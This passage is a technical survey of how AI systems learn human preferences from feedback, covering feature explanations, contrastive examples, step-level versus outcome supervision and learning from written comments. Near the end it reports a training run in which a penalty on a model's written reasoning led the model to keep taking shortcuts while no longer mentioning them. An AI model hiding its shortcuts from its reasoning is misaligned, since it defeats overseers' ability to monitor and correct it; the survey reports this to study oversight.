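Each exception can thus cause up to m further mistakes. If every group has its own label, another of Sabato's methods makes only about six mistakes per exception on average, however many groups there are. This method doesn't help when the only labels are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", because many groups then share a label.

If exceptions keep arriving at random, the learner never stops making mistakes, so the relevant measure is its long-run error rate. With four groups and exceptions in 5% of cases, Sabato's simple method is guaranteed to make mistakes in at most 20% of cases. A third method gets as close to 5% as desired. It first uses corrections to collect the features that separate common groups, then uses only those features to find the list of rules that best fits a fresh set of labels. Sabato leaves open whether a computer can do this efficiently.

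### A dimension for teachers who explain

These results depend on the assumption about groups, which *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) drops. The paper defines a teacher as two functions, one that labels each case and one that gives the feature the teacher would name for each pair of cases. The learner starts with a class of possible teachers instead of a class of possible rules.

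Bar Oz and colleagues measure difficulty by the DFF dimension, the length of the longest run of mistakes that an opponent can force. In each round, the opponent presents a case, the learner predicts a label and points to an earlier case, and the opponent declares the prediction wrong and names a feature. Whatever the learner answers, everything the opponent has said must fit at least one teacher in the class. They prove that the DFF dimension equals the fewest mistakes that any method without randomness can guarantee. The Littlestone dimension is the equivalent measure when the learner receives only labels.

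A rule that requires three conditions has a DFF dimension of 3, so no such method can guarantee fewer than three corrections in the running example. An AI that starts by rejecting everything also needs at most three corrections, but its first mistake is a wrong refusal instead of a wrong approval.

How much an explanation reduces a learner's mistakes depends on what the teacher names. Suppose one feature out of infinitely many decides every verdict. An opponent can force a learner who sees only labels to make a mistake in every round, but if the teacher names the deciding feature in the first correction, the learner makes no more mistakes. A teacher might instead say only "because it is this particular booking". Bar Oz and colleagues prove that such explanations do not reduce the number of mistakes an opponent can force, because the DFF dimension then equals the Littlestone dimension.

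They also give a general way to handle teachers who make mistakes. If the dimension is d, the learner runs a method that makes at most d mistakes with a perfect teacher, and restarts it after d + 1 mistakes. Each restart means at least one reply was wrong, so k rounds with wrong replies lead to at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes. The table compares the guarantees for the running example, which has one group for acceptable bookings and one for each of the three conditions a booking can fail.

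| Wrong rounds, k | Dasgupta and Sabato | Sabato | Restarting, from Bar Oz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 12 | 3 |
| 1 | 45 | 16 | 7 |
| 10 | 630 | 52 | 43 |

To use these methods as they stand, the AI needs the number of conditions, which determines when a rule is too long or when to restart. Sabato shows that a learner can do without this number, but with a somewhat higher limit.

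In some classes, explanations make learning more vulnerable to the teacher's errors. With labels alone, k wrong answers from the teacher add only about k mistakes to the learner's total, plus a smaller term that grows with the square root of kd. Bar Oz and colleagues construct classes in which a learner with explanations makes about (k + 1)d mistakes, whatever method it uses. They borrow a technique from cryptography that splits a secret into parts so that d parts reveal all of it and d − 1 reveal nothing. If the learner keeps pointing to an earlier case that the teacher mislabeled, the explanations it receives are worthless, but it can't discover this until it has collected d of them.

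### Showing a similar case with the opposite label

A teacher can also explain a verdict without naming a feature, by showing a similar case that gets the opposite verdict. Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*, study a learner that asks about a case and receives its label together with a second labelled case. They concentrate on two ways of choosing the second case:

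- In the minimum distance model, it is the closest case with the opposite label.
- In the proximity model, it is any case with the opposite label within a distance that the learner sets. If there is none, the teacher says so.

The learner knows which model the teacher follows, so it can rule out any target for which the teacher would have shown a different case.

In the running example, the distance between two outcomes is the number of conditions on which they differ. Under the minimum distance model, the AI asks about an outcome that fails all 100 conditions. The closest acceptable outcome meets exactly the three required conditions, so one question reveals the rule. This works for any list of required conditions, whereas membership queries alone can take 100 questions for the longest lists. Under the proximity model, the AI in effect asks whether any outcome that meets at most r conditions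 is acceptable. It needs at most seven questions to find the smallest r for which the answer is yes.

A small change to the rule can remove the whole saving. Suppose each booking comes with a tick-box. If the box is empty, the person answers "Should the AI book this?", and if it is ticked, they answer "Should the AI avoid this?" The closest case with the opposite answer is now always the same booking with the box changed, so the AI learns nothing about the conditions from it and may again need 100 questions.

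The saving can also disappear for more ordinary rules, such as a list that begins "if refundable, accept; otherwise, if overnight, reject". The closest contrast may change only these first two features, while the rest of the list depends on a particular combination of the other 98. In the worst case, the learner then needs about 2^98 questions to find it.

The large reduction also depends on the person finding the closest contrast. If the traveller responds to a terrible booking with an ordinary good one that meets 50 conditions, an AI that assumes this is the closest good booking will require all 50. If the person can choose the second case freely, they can use it to encode the target, as they can with chosen examples. Mansouri and colleagues therefore focus on natural measures of distance.

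### Explanations that rule out whole sets of rules

Some explanations apply to every case at once, such as "the airline's logo should make no difference". Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, treat explanations like this as constraints on the hypothesis class. In practice, an expert states how the model should behave on k sample cases, and the learner keeps only the rules that comply, within a tolerance τ. With n labelled cases, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the learned rule is at most the sum of three terms:

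- the error of the best rule that meets a slightly stricter version of the constraint
- 2R, where R measures how well the rules that meet a slightly looser version can fit random labels on n cases
- 2√(ln(4/δ) / (2n)), an allowance for an unlucky sample

An explanation helps by shrinking R. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, an expert might be able to say roughly which direction the weights point in. With 1,000 features, cases spread evenly over a sphere, and an expert's direction that is within about 6 degrees, the bound on R falls to about a tenth of its usual value. Because this bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, n, the learner needs about a hundredth as many labels to reach the same bound. The allowance for an unlucky sample doesn't change, so the total saving is smaller.

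The first term is the error caused by a wrong explanation. In the running example, suppose the traveller says that only the first 20 conditions could matter. The number of candidate rules falls from 2^100 to 2^20, and the PAC bound falls from about 7,230 random labels to about 1,690. But if one of the three required conditions is outside the first 20, no remaining rule is right. If each condition holds in half of all bookings, even the best remaining rule gets one booking in eight wrong, however many labels the AI collects.

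Imperfect explanations can still help when labels are scarce. Pukdee and colleagues classified YouTube comments and Yelp reviews with help from experts' rules of thumb, such as that the word "delicious" suggests a positive review. Although these explanations were noisy, their method beat the alternatives in most of the settings they tried.

### Can people name what moved them?

All of these savings require people to know which features drive their judgements. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in an influential paper that people are largely unaware of what drives them, and that their explanations are mostly guesses made afterwards. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found more self-knowledge in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films described by nine attributes, then rated how much weight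 they had given each attribute. Morris and colleagues compared these ratings with the weights that best explained the choices.

| Choices | Average correlation | Leaving out people who used only one attribute | Each person's top three attributes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, first study | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Homes, second study | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

Other people who saw all of a participant's choices were less accurate about that participant's weights than the participant was, so participants seem to have had some direct insight into their own decisions. Participants knew less about how they had combined the attributes, for example whether they had looked at only the most important one.

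This is indirect evidence about moral judgement. The participants chose homes and films and rated attributes that the researchers listed, whereas a teacher who corrects an AI has to think of the feature themselves, and for a single case. People also have more reason to give a respectable explanation when the question is moral. A landlord who rejects a tenant because of their accent may say the reason was income. The AI will then predict that the landlord will accept the next applicant with a higher income, which will be wrong if that applicant has the same accent. The stated reason may still be the better guide to what the landlord would endorse on reflection, but the theory of feature feedback treats it simply as an exception.

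### When the learner has no matching feature

A learner can use an explanation only if it can tell which later cases have the named feature. Suppose a traveller rejects a hotel because the street "felt unsafe", and the AI has no information about safety. It can record that this hotel is unacceptable, but the explanation doesn't help it judge other hotels.

If the third condition in the running example is missing from the AI's list of 100, the AI learns the other two from two corrections, but half of the bookings it approves may still be bad, as when a teacher overlooks a condition. Further corrections don't help because they all name the missing condition.

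The AI at least learns from explanations which feature it lacks. With labels alone, it would have verdicts that no rule fits, and a robust learner may dismiss these as exceptions. When the traveller says "unsafe" five times, the AI knows which feature to add and can ask for crime figures or the traveller's own ratings of neighborhoods. Using a substitute such as hotel price is riskier, because it will match what the traveller means in many cases but not in others. The learner will count each mismatch as the traveller's mistake, even though the explanation was correct.

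## Judging single steps and showing the reasoning, from 2022

An explanation tells the learner why a verdict was wrong. In a task with several steps, such as solving an equation or planning a trip, a teacher can also show the learner where it went wrong. Judging each step is called process supervision, and giving one judgement on the whole is called outcome supervision, which includes the whole-answer comparisons used in RLHF. If a trip takes ten bookings, a thumbs-down on the trip carries at most one bit, while a tick or a cross for each booking carries up to ten bits in all. However, someone has to judge all ten bookings.

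### Two experiments in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on each reasoning step (process supervision) with feedback on only the final answer (outcome supervision), using grade-school problems. They counted wrong final answers and flawed reasoning behind right answers. Outcome supervision reduced wrong answers about as well as process supervision and needed fewer labels. Sound reasoning required feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback. At best, they cut wrong answers from 16.8% to 12.7%, and flawed reasoning among correct solutions from 14.0% to 3.4%. Reward models trained only on final answers also tended to agree with people's judgements of the steps.

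*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a model, stopping at the first mistake in each. One reward model was trained on these labels and another on whether final answers were right. Each was then used to pick the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote among the answers. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the difference may not be due only to the kind of label. In a smaller test, both kinds of reward model were trained on the same solutions, and a large reward model supplied the labels instead of people. Step labels still did better.

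### Step checkers in 2026

Developers still use step-level feedback, but people now supply less of it. Instead, developers often have a program finish the solution many times from a given step and label the step correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. This takes a lot of computing, and it can label a mistaken step correct when an attempt reaches the right answer by luck.

Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a step checker without step labels. A language model reads a solution, reasons about it, marks each step and predicts whether the final answer is right. The reward depends only on that prediction. After training on 3,200 solutions, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistaken step, up from 60.3. A checker trained on the human labels from *Let's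 Verify Step by Step* scored 56.5, but it started from an older model. In a fairer comparison, two checkers started from the same model. The one trained with the new method scored 77.7, and the one trained on machine-made step labels scored 61.7. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 without such training.

Fan and colleagues also give a lower bound, in bits, on how much information the model's reasoning must contain about which steps are correct. The bound is the uncertainty about the final answer before the reasoning, minus an allowance for the model's remaining errors and minus the uncertainty that would remain if it were known which steps were correct. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the model's final answer is wrong 5% of the time, which makes the allowance 0.29 bits. If knowing which steps are correct would leave 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the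 reasoning must contain at least 0.61 bits about them. If it would leave 0.7 bits, the bound is almost zero.

Correct steps in mathematics almost always lead to a correct answer, but sensible steps in other tasks may not lead to a good result. For example, a trip can go badly even if every booking was sensible. In tests on multi-turn tasks with software tools, the same training raised the share of first mistakes found only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

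### When one verdict on the whole is nearly enough

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that a learner that gets only overall verdicts, and so has to work out which steps deserve the credit, doesn't need exponentially more data than one that gets a verdict on each step. This holds if the data covers the relevant behavior well enough.

The learner has a fixed set of records, each showing the steps taken and the total reward. Coverage compares how often a new policy takes each action in each state with how often that action and state appear together in the records. Suppose a trip has ten steps with two options each, the choices in the records were made at random, and earlier choices don't affect later options. A policy that always makes the same ten choices takes each of those actions twice as often as they appear in the records, so its coverage ratio, C,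 is 2. If the learner had to compare whole trips instead, the ratio would be 2^10, or 1,024.

The learner looks for a function that gives each step a reward so that the sums match the recorded totals. With n records, H steps, totals between 0 and 1, and a finite class R of reward functions, its error in valuing a new policy is, apart from a constant factor, at most:

√(H³ C ln(|R|/δ) / n)

Doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the number of records needed by eight, if C stays the same.

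The proof has to deal with errors that cancel out. Suppose the learner overrates refundable fares by 0.3 and underrates central hotels by 0.3. Its total is right for any trip with both. But if the choice of hotel doesn't depend on the fare, the records also include trips with a refundable fare and a distant hotel, for which the total is 0.3 too high.

Jia and colleagues generalize this using the Markov property, which means that once the current state is known, earlier steps don't help predict later ones. If the error built up before a frequently visited state varied a lot between trips, later steps couldn't consistently cancel it, so the error in the total would vary too. Since the totals fit the data, the error before such a state must be nearly constant, and so must the error after it. States where this fails are rare in the records, and the new policy visits them at most C times as often.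 On most of its trips, the errors therefore stay stable from one step to the next, and their sum is small. The learner may still credit the wrong step, for example by adding 0.3 to every fare and subtracting it from every hotel, but this changes neither the totals nor the best choices.

The result is less useful for language models that write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Their state is all the text so far, so covering the last state means covering the whole answer. In the ten-step example, C would rise from 2 to 1,024. Step judgements wouldn't solve this, because the usual guarantees for process supervision depend on the same ratio.

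Jia and colleagues also examine how to turn the results of repeated attempts into rewards for steps. One safe choice is an action's advantage, which is how much it improves the expected result over following some reference policy from the same state. Using the expected future reward instead can fail, because a late reward is counted again at every earlier step. For example, suppose one route earns 1 point at the first of three steps and another earns 0.8 at the third. The first route is better, but adding up the expected future rewards over the three steps gives it 1 point and the second route 2.4.

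### One extra factor for the number of steps

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how many extra records a learner needs when it sees only total rewards. In their setting, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and each record gives one total that may be noisy but is right on average. To come within ε of the best policy, their method needs on the order of H⁴C/ε² records, ignoring logarithmic factors. They prove that no method can improve on H⁴/ε² in general, even with good coverage. The corresponding lower limit for learners that see every step's reward is H³/ε², so seeing only totals raises the limit by a factor of H.

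For a ten-step task, that means about ten times as many records. But each record needs one judgement instead of ten, so the two methods need about the same number of judgements. If judging a whole trip takes as long as judging one booking, outcome supervision takes the teacher no extra time, although someone has to produce ten times as many trips.

### When judging only the whole fails

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study an AI that gathers its own experience. Their upper bound depends on coverability, which is low if a single mix of states and actions covers every policy the AI might try. When coverability is low, outcome supervision again needs only about H times as much data as process supervision.

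They also construct two-step tasks where the gap is exponential. The reward depends on d unknown weights, and the AI already knows what each action leads to. With a reward for each step, it needs about d²/ε² attempts. With only the total, the number of attempts grows exponentially with d. Chen and colleagues show that learning from the total is as hard as a known problem in which the reward is zero unless the AI's choice points in nearly the right direction in d-dimensional space, so almost every attempt earns nothing, as in the password problem.

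These results differ in whether they assume good coverage, meaning that the learner has seen actions similar to any it might later take. With good coverage, it can work out the credit for each step from totals. In the two-step tasks, it has to generalize from a few attempts using the simple form of the reward function, which the total obscures.

Chen and colleagues also warn against fitting a reward model first and then exploring as if it were right. The AI may get stuck collecting data that can't correct the model, in the worst case no matter how much experience it gets. Their method avoids this by choosing the reward model and the estimates of long-term value together.

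Good coverage isn't enough if the overall reward isn't a sum of rewards for each step. Ren and Xie consider tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds. They prove that a learner with fixed records may need about 2^H of them, even if C is at most 2. For 20 steps, their bound implies at least 262,000 records to bring the expected shortfall in the success rate below one in eight. If each step has one right option out of two, a single record with every step marked right or wrong would reveal all 20 right options.

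| Setting | Assumption | Extra cost of judging only the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed records, step rewards add up | Good coverage | One factor of H |
| The AI gathers experience, step rewards add up | Low coverability | About one factor of H |
| The AI gathers experience, step rewards add up | Only a simple form of reward function | Can be exponential in d |
| Fixed records, every step must succeed | Good coverage | Can be exponential in H |

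The last row may be the most relevant to human values. Like the traveller judging a booking, people often let one serious fault in a plan outweigh everything else. An AI that assumes a plan's value is the sum of its steps' values could accept a ten-step plan with one disastrous step because the other nine were excellent.

### The three conditions, step by step

Suppose the AI settles the 100 conditions one at a time as it makes a booking, and the traveller marks every step that makes the booking unacceptable. If the AI could make a booking that fails all 100 conditions, the traveller would mark three steps, and those marks would reveal the whole rule.

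With random bookings in which each condition holds half the time, the traveller marks all three conditions within about three bookings on average. The AI can't rule out a fourth until every other condition has failed in some booking without the traveller marking it. Eleven bookings are enough for this about 95% of the time, but it would take about 88 bookings if the traveller judged only whole bookings. The AI needs fewer bookings because it also learns from the unacceptable ones, which the striking-out method ignores.

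However, if the traveller has to judge each of the 100 steps separately, 11 bookings require 1,100 judgements. The 88 whole-booking labels take 88 minutes at one minute each, so judging the steps is faster only if each one takes less than five seconds.

### Learning from worked reasoning

A teacher can also do the task and show the steps. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, model this as the same rule applied T times. Each application takes the question and everything written so far and adds one symbol. The last symbol is the answer. The learner trains on either the answers alone or the whole chains, and is tested only on the answers.

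Suppose the reasoning has T steps, each written as 0 or 1, and let d be the VC dimension of the rules for a single step. Joshi and colleagues show that when the learner sees only answers, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to Td, and that some classes need this many. When the learner also sees the reasoning, the number grows at most in proportion to d log T. Each worked example then provides T ordinary examples of what to write next, whereas a learner that sees only the answer has to allow for up to 2^T hidden sequences of steps that could lead to it.

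Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (April 2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, proved that with visible reasoning the number of examples needn't depend on T. With answers only, they found that the number can grow with T at nearly any natural rate between constant and linear, depending on the class. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, then reached the best possible rate for two symbols, (d + log(1/δ))/ε up to a constant factor. Their simple method trains several rules on random resamples of the examples and lets them vote on each symbol. One rule may make a mistake somewhere in a long chain, but different rules err at different steps, so the majority is usually right at every step. For 1,000 steps and a 5% risk of failure, 16 rules are enough.

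Visible reasoning can also reduce computing time. In one class that Joshi and colleagues study, each new symbol depends on whether a weighted sum of the last d symbols passes a threshold. A learner that sees the reasoning can find suitable weights quickly by linear programming. If it sees only answers, no polynomial-time method exists under a standard assumption that follows from the hardness of breaking RSA. Membership queries remove the same kind of barrier for automata.

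They also construct a class that can imitate any short computer program. The number of examples needed depends mainly on the program's length, even if it takes far longer to run. When the reasoning is visible, the learning time is polynomial in the program's running time. If someone's values worked like a short procedure with many steps, an AI could in principle learn them this way from a modest number of worked examples, but the person would have to write out every intermediate step in the form the learner expects.

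### What one worked example is worth

For a finite class, the basic bound of Joshi and colleagues is the same with or without visible reasoning. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure the benefit that this bound misses. Take every rule whose answers are wrong in more than a share ε of cases, and find the probability p that it gives both the same answer and the same reasoning as the target on a random case. The chain-of-thought information, I(ε), is the smallest value of −ln p among these rules. The number of examples that is enough is then:

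m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε)

This is the finite-class PAC bound with I(ε) in place of ε. The proof is nearly the same, since a bad rule matches all m worked examples with probability at most e^(−mI(ε)). I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so visible reasoning can't make the bound worse if some rule in the class produces both the right answers and the right reasoning.

In the running example, suppose the reasoning lists the required conditions that a booking fails. One of the hardest rules to exclude requires the right three conditions and one more. This rule's verdicts differ from the traveller's in only one booking in 16, but its reasoning differs in half of them, whenever the extra condition fails. Showing the reasoning therefore raises the information from −ln(15/16), or about 0.065, to −ln(1/2), or about 0.69, and lowers the bound from about 1,120 bookings to 105. The learner actually needs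 about 11, as with marked steps, because the list gives it the same information.

The saving can be larger for rules about sequences. In the earlier example of an assistant that must ask before each payment, L\* needed ten membership queries and two equivalence queries. If the learner instead sees the machine's state and the verdict after every action, the single sequence ask, ask, pay, pay, ask, pay reveals the whole rule, because it takes every action in every state.

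Altabaa and colleagues simulated a small automaton on sequences of ten symbols and found that one example with visible states was worth roughly 600 examples without them. Most of the benefit remained when they revealed only the first part of each sequence of states. For a threshold rule with a window of eight symbols and 16 steps, the predicted gain was only about sixfold, and the measured gain was about fivefold.

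The reasoning can also carry no useful information, for example if it varies independently of the answers. It can even do harm when one of the learner's candidate rules fits the answers but none fits the reasoning. Suppose the traveller writes reasons in a private shorthand that no candidate rule would produce. A learner that scores rules on answers and reasoning together will then count every rule as wrong on every booking, even the rule that gives the right verdicts, so it would do better to score them on the answers alone.

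### When a penalty reaches the written reasoning

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is also safer, because it rewards a model for reasoning in ways that people endorse. The argument depends on the written steps being the ones that lead to the answer, and training can make that less true.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but this didn't mean the model took fewer. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

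This was one accidental run, and it doesn't show that all step-level feedback has the same effect. In the 2023 experiment, the steps were part of the solution people wanted, and people could check each one. A travel assistant's bookings and messages are similar, because a teacher can see what the assistant did. If the teacher instead penalizes the assistant for writing "I'll skip the refund policy" in its reasoning, it may learn to leave that sentence out and still skip the policy.

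## Feedback in ordinary language and general measures of feedback, from 2025

Most theories of feedback fix the form of the teacher's reply in advance, as a label, a comparison or the name of a feature. But someone correcting an assistant usually writes a sentence, which may contain a verdict, a reason and a suggestion. Researchers have recently tried to measure how much a learner can gain from replies of any form.

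### Learning from words when the reward is hidden

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, study a learner that receives only written feedback. In each round it takes an action, such as proposing a trip, and someone comments on it. Each action also has a reward between 0 and 1, which the learner never sees. The learner tries to keep its regret low, meaning the total reward it loses by not taking the best action every time.

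A hypothesis in this model is a text, such as "the traveller needs a refundable fare and hates stopovers", that describes the problem fully enough to determine both the rewards and the replies. Xu and colleagues assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is true, and that:

1. Given a hypothesis, the learner can work out how good each action would be.
2. The learner has a checker that compares a hypothesis with the reply to an action. It returns a loss, ℓ, between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the hypothesis fits.
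3. On average, no hypothesis fits the replies better than the true one.

The learner only has to recognize when a reply contradicts a hypothesis; it doesn't need to know how people choose their words. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the learner guesses heads. The reply "miss" is consistent with all three hypotheses, but if the reply is "miss, and the coin seems to favor tails", a good checker can reject 0.5.

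Other kinds of feedback fit the same model with a different checker. For a comparison, the checker tests whether the hypothesis ranks the two options the same way the person did. For a demonstration, it tests whether the action shown is the best one under the hypothesis.

### Transfer eluder dimension

Xu and colleagues measure the difficulty of learning by the transfer eluder dimension, which is the length of the longest series of actions a learner could try whose rewards it can't yet predict. It can't predict an action's reward if two hypotheses both fit the replies so far but disagree about that reward. The series is short if each reply is informative.

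In symbols, an action a depends on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ, with tolerance ε, if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

Σᵢ (E[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η)] − ℓ_min(aᵢ)) ≤ ε²

also satisfies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε. Here O is the reply that the person would give if η′ were true, E is the average over such replies, ℓ_min is the lowest average loss that any hypothesis achieves on them, and r_η is the reward under η. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which, for ε or some larger tolerance, no action depends on the ones before it.

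The main example is a hidden sequence of L steps, each chosen from a set S of k symbols. Only the exact sequence earns a reward. Xu and colleagues describe the steps as parts of the reasoning in a mathematics problem, but they could also be the stages of a trip. The last column of the table is for a trip with four stages and ten options per stage.

| Reply to a wrong sequence | Transfer eluder dimension, at most on the order of | Wrong trips before the AI must know the answer |
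|---|---|---|
| Only that it is wrong (the reward) | k^L | 9,999 |
| The position of the first mistake | kL | 36 |
| The first mistake and its correction | L | 4 |
| The whole correct sequence | 1 | 1 |

If the traveller only says no, each reply rules out one of 10,000 possible trips. If they name the first wrong stage, the AI can settle the stages in order, trying at most nine wrong options for each. If they correct a stage by giving the right option, the AI can settle that stage immediately.

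The definition needs a slight change to give these figures. As written, it allows a different pair of hypotheses for each action, so the AI could list 9,000 trips, none of which depends on the ones before it, even when the traveller points out the first mistake. For each trip, some pair of hypotheses differs only in the last stage, predicts the same replies to all the earlier trips, and disagrees about this one. The proof for this example keeps η′ fixed as the truth. With that change, and a checker that returns 1 for any contradiction and 0 otherwise, the figures are right.

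Xu and colleagues also prove that learning from words is no harder than learning from rewards, as measured by this dimension, if the checker can detect from the words any difference that would show up in the rewards. Random text doesn't meet this condition and makes the dimension infinite.

A problem with a large dimension can still be easy. In the example with 100 candidate conditions, of which three matter, the dimension for yes/no verdicts is more than 10^30. A learner could ask about almost every unacceptable outcome in turn, starting with those that fail the most conditions, and some rule that fits the earlier answers would always accept the next outcome. Yet 25 well-designed questions are enough. Xu and colleagues give another example, where the reply identifies the best action but gives no information about the others. If a traveller says "book the 10:15 to Lisbon", the AI knows what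 to do, although the dimension may be infinite. But if the 10:15 is full, the reply doesn't help the AI choose another flight.

### HELiX

HELiX, the learning algorithm that Xu and colleagues propose, repeats these steps:

1. It keeps the hypotheses that fit the replies so far almost as well as the best one does.
2. If some action is the best one under every remaining hypothesis, it takes that action.
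3. Otherwise, it finds the hypothesis that promises the highest reward and takes that hypothesis's best action. Either the action turns out well, or the reply helps to rule the hypothesis out.

The second step lets the algorithm act well without finding out exactly what someone wants. In the example with 100 conditions, an outcome that meets all of them is acceptable under every possible rule. If such an outcome exists, HELiX chooses it immediately and never learns which three conditions matter.

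After T rounds, HELiX's regret is at most proportional to T^(3/4) times the square root of the transfer eluder dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors in T and the number of hypotheses. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it can take 16 times as many rounds. With a checker based on squared errors in predicted scores, halving it takes four times as many.

The general guarantee is very loose. If the traveller in the trip example points out the first mistake each time, the bound, with the constants in the proof, does not rule out failure in every round until about 23 million rounds have passed. The bound is this loose because the proof allows for noisy replies. If the replies are always accurate, a learner that drops every contradicted hypothesis finds the right trip in at most 37 attempts.

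To test the idea, Xu and colleagues used a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, for all three steps. At each turn, the model generated three hypotheses with an action for each, then scored every action under every hypothesis. If the same action scored highest under all three hypotheses, the program took it. Otherwise, it took the action with the highest single score. They compared this method with asking the model for one hypothesis and one action.

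The experiments tested HELiX on two games, Battleship and Minesweeper, with at most 20 turns each. In Battleship, the model had to find three hidden ships in each of 20 layouts. After each shot it received a map and a message such as "Hit at D2!", while a hidden score recorded its progress. HELiX earned more total reward than the baseline in both games, by a large margin in Minesweeper. It did worse without the second step.

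HELiX also used 4.02 times as many tokens as the baseline in Battleship and 3.73 times as many in Minesweeper. The main comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from the algorithm rather than the extra computing. The replies were also short, accurate and generated by a program, so the experiment provides little evidence about comments that people write themselves.

### One yes/no question per example

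At the other extreme, a teacher may be willing to answer only one yes/no question about each case. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *PAC Learning with Query Feedback*, study how many cases a learner then needs. Each case has one correct label out of K. The learner sees a random case, asks whether its label belongs to a set chosen from a fixed family, and moves on to the next case. Unlike Angluin's learners, it cannot design the cases it asks about.

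Suppose a traveller rejects trips for one of eight reasons: the price, the fees, the refund terms, the deposit, the departure time, the arrival time, the stopovers or the airport. A one-label question such as "Was it the price?" covers one reason, while a halving question such as "Was it about money?" covers the first four.

To measure how well a family of questions separates a set C of labels, Hutton and colleagues consider every plan for asking them, where each question can depend on earlier answers. If a plan asks at most t questions and sorts the labels into g groups, its cost is:

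t × (|C| − 1) / (g − 1)

Here |C| is the number of labels, and the cost of separating C is the lowest cost of any plan. For eight labels:

- **One-label questions.** Each question can split off only one label, so t questions make at most t + 1 groups. The cost is t × 7/t = 7, however many questions the plan asks.
- **Halving questions.** One question makes two groups, at a cost of 7. Two make four groups, at a cost of 2 × 7/3, or about 4.7. Three separate all eight labels, at a cost of 3 × 7/7 = 3. No family of yes/no questions can do better, because the cost is never less than log₂ |C|.

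If all eight reasons are equally likely, a learner that asks three one-label questions about the same trip can guess the reason correctly half the time, while one that asks three halving questions is always right.

The query dimension, D, extends this cost to a whole hypothesis class. It is defined using sets of cases in which each case still has several possible labels even after the learner knows the labels of all the others. The total for a set is the sum, over its cases, of the lowest cost that can arise for separating those remaining labels, and D is the largest such total. If there are 100 kinds of trip, and the traveller's reason for rejecting one kind reveals nothing about the others, D is 700 with one-label questions and 300 with halving questions.

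To reach an error of at most ε, a learner needs a number of examples at least on the order of D/ε, apart from trivial classes. Hutton and colleagues give a method that needs at most on the order of D²/ε, ignoring powers of the logarithms of K and 1/δ, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. It works as follows:

1. For each case, the learner starts with a list of all the labels that might be right.
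2. It plans a series of questions that would cut the list in half. Since it can ask only one question per example, it draws one at random from the plan, favoring questions that concern many labels.
3. From the answers, it learns to predict what the teacher would say to any of these questions about a new case.
4. It keeps only the labels that fit the predictions well, which at least halves each list, and then repeats the process with new examples.

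One factor of D comes from the number of examples needed to learn to predict the answers, and the other from how accurate the predictions must be. Accuracy matters because a plan can be up to about D questions long, and small errors can remove the right label from the list. If the family always has a question that splits the remaining labels fairly evenly, the plans are short and the second factor disappears, so the number of examples is on the order of D/ε, ignoring logarithms. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (2026) already found the equivalent result for one-label questions. In the trip example, halving questions therefore reduce the main term by a factor of 7/3.

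The query dimension adds nothing when the only labels are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", because a single question reveals the label. In that case D is the VC dimension, which is 100 for rules that can require any combination of 100 conditions.

Hutton and colleagues also assume truthful answers and one correct label per case, but many requests to an AI have several good answers. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) shows that when the number of possible answers is finite, a learner told only whether its own answer is right can learn the same classes as one shown all the right answers. The learner told only "yes" or "no" may need many more examples, because each "yes" identifies only one good answer and each "no" rules out only one bad one.

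### How much agents must say to agree

Both of these measures assume one learner and one source of feedback. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, by Aran Nayebi, instead studies how much N agents, both people and AI systems, must communicate to agree on M objectives. Each objective assigns every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is true, and each has some private information. They exchange messages until, for every objective, any two agents' estimates of its value differ by at most ε with high probability.

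The agents know the objectives and are uncertain only about the state. The model therefore applies to value learning only if the state includes what people want. Nayebi proves three lower bounds on the number of bits the agents must exchange in the worst case. In the table, D is the number of possible states rather than the query dimension, as it was above, and ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are.

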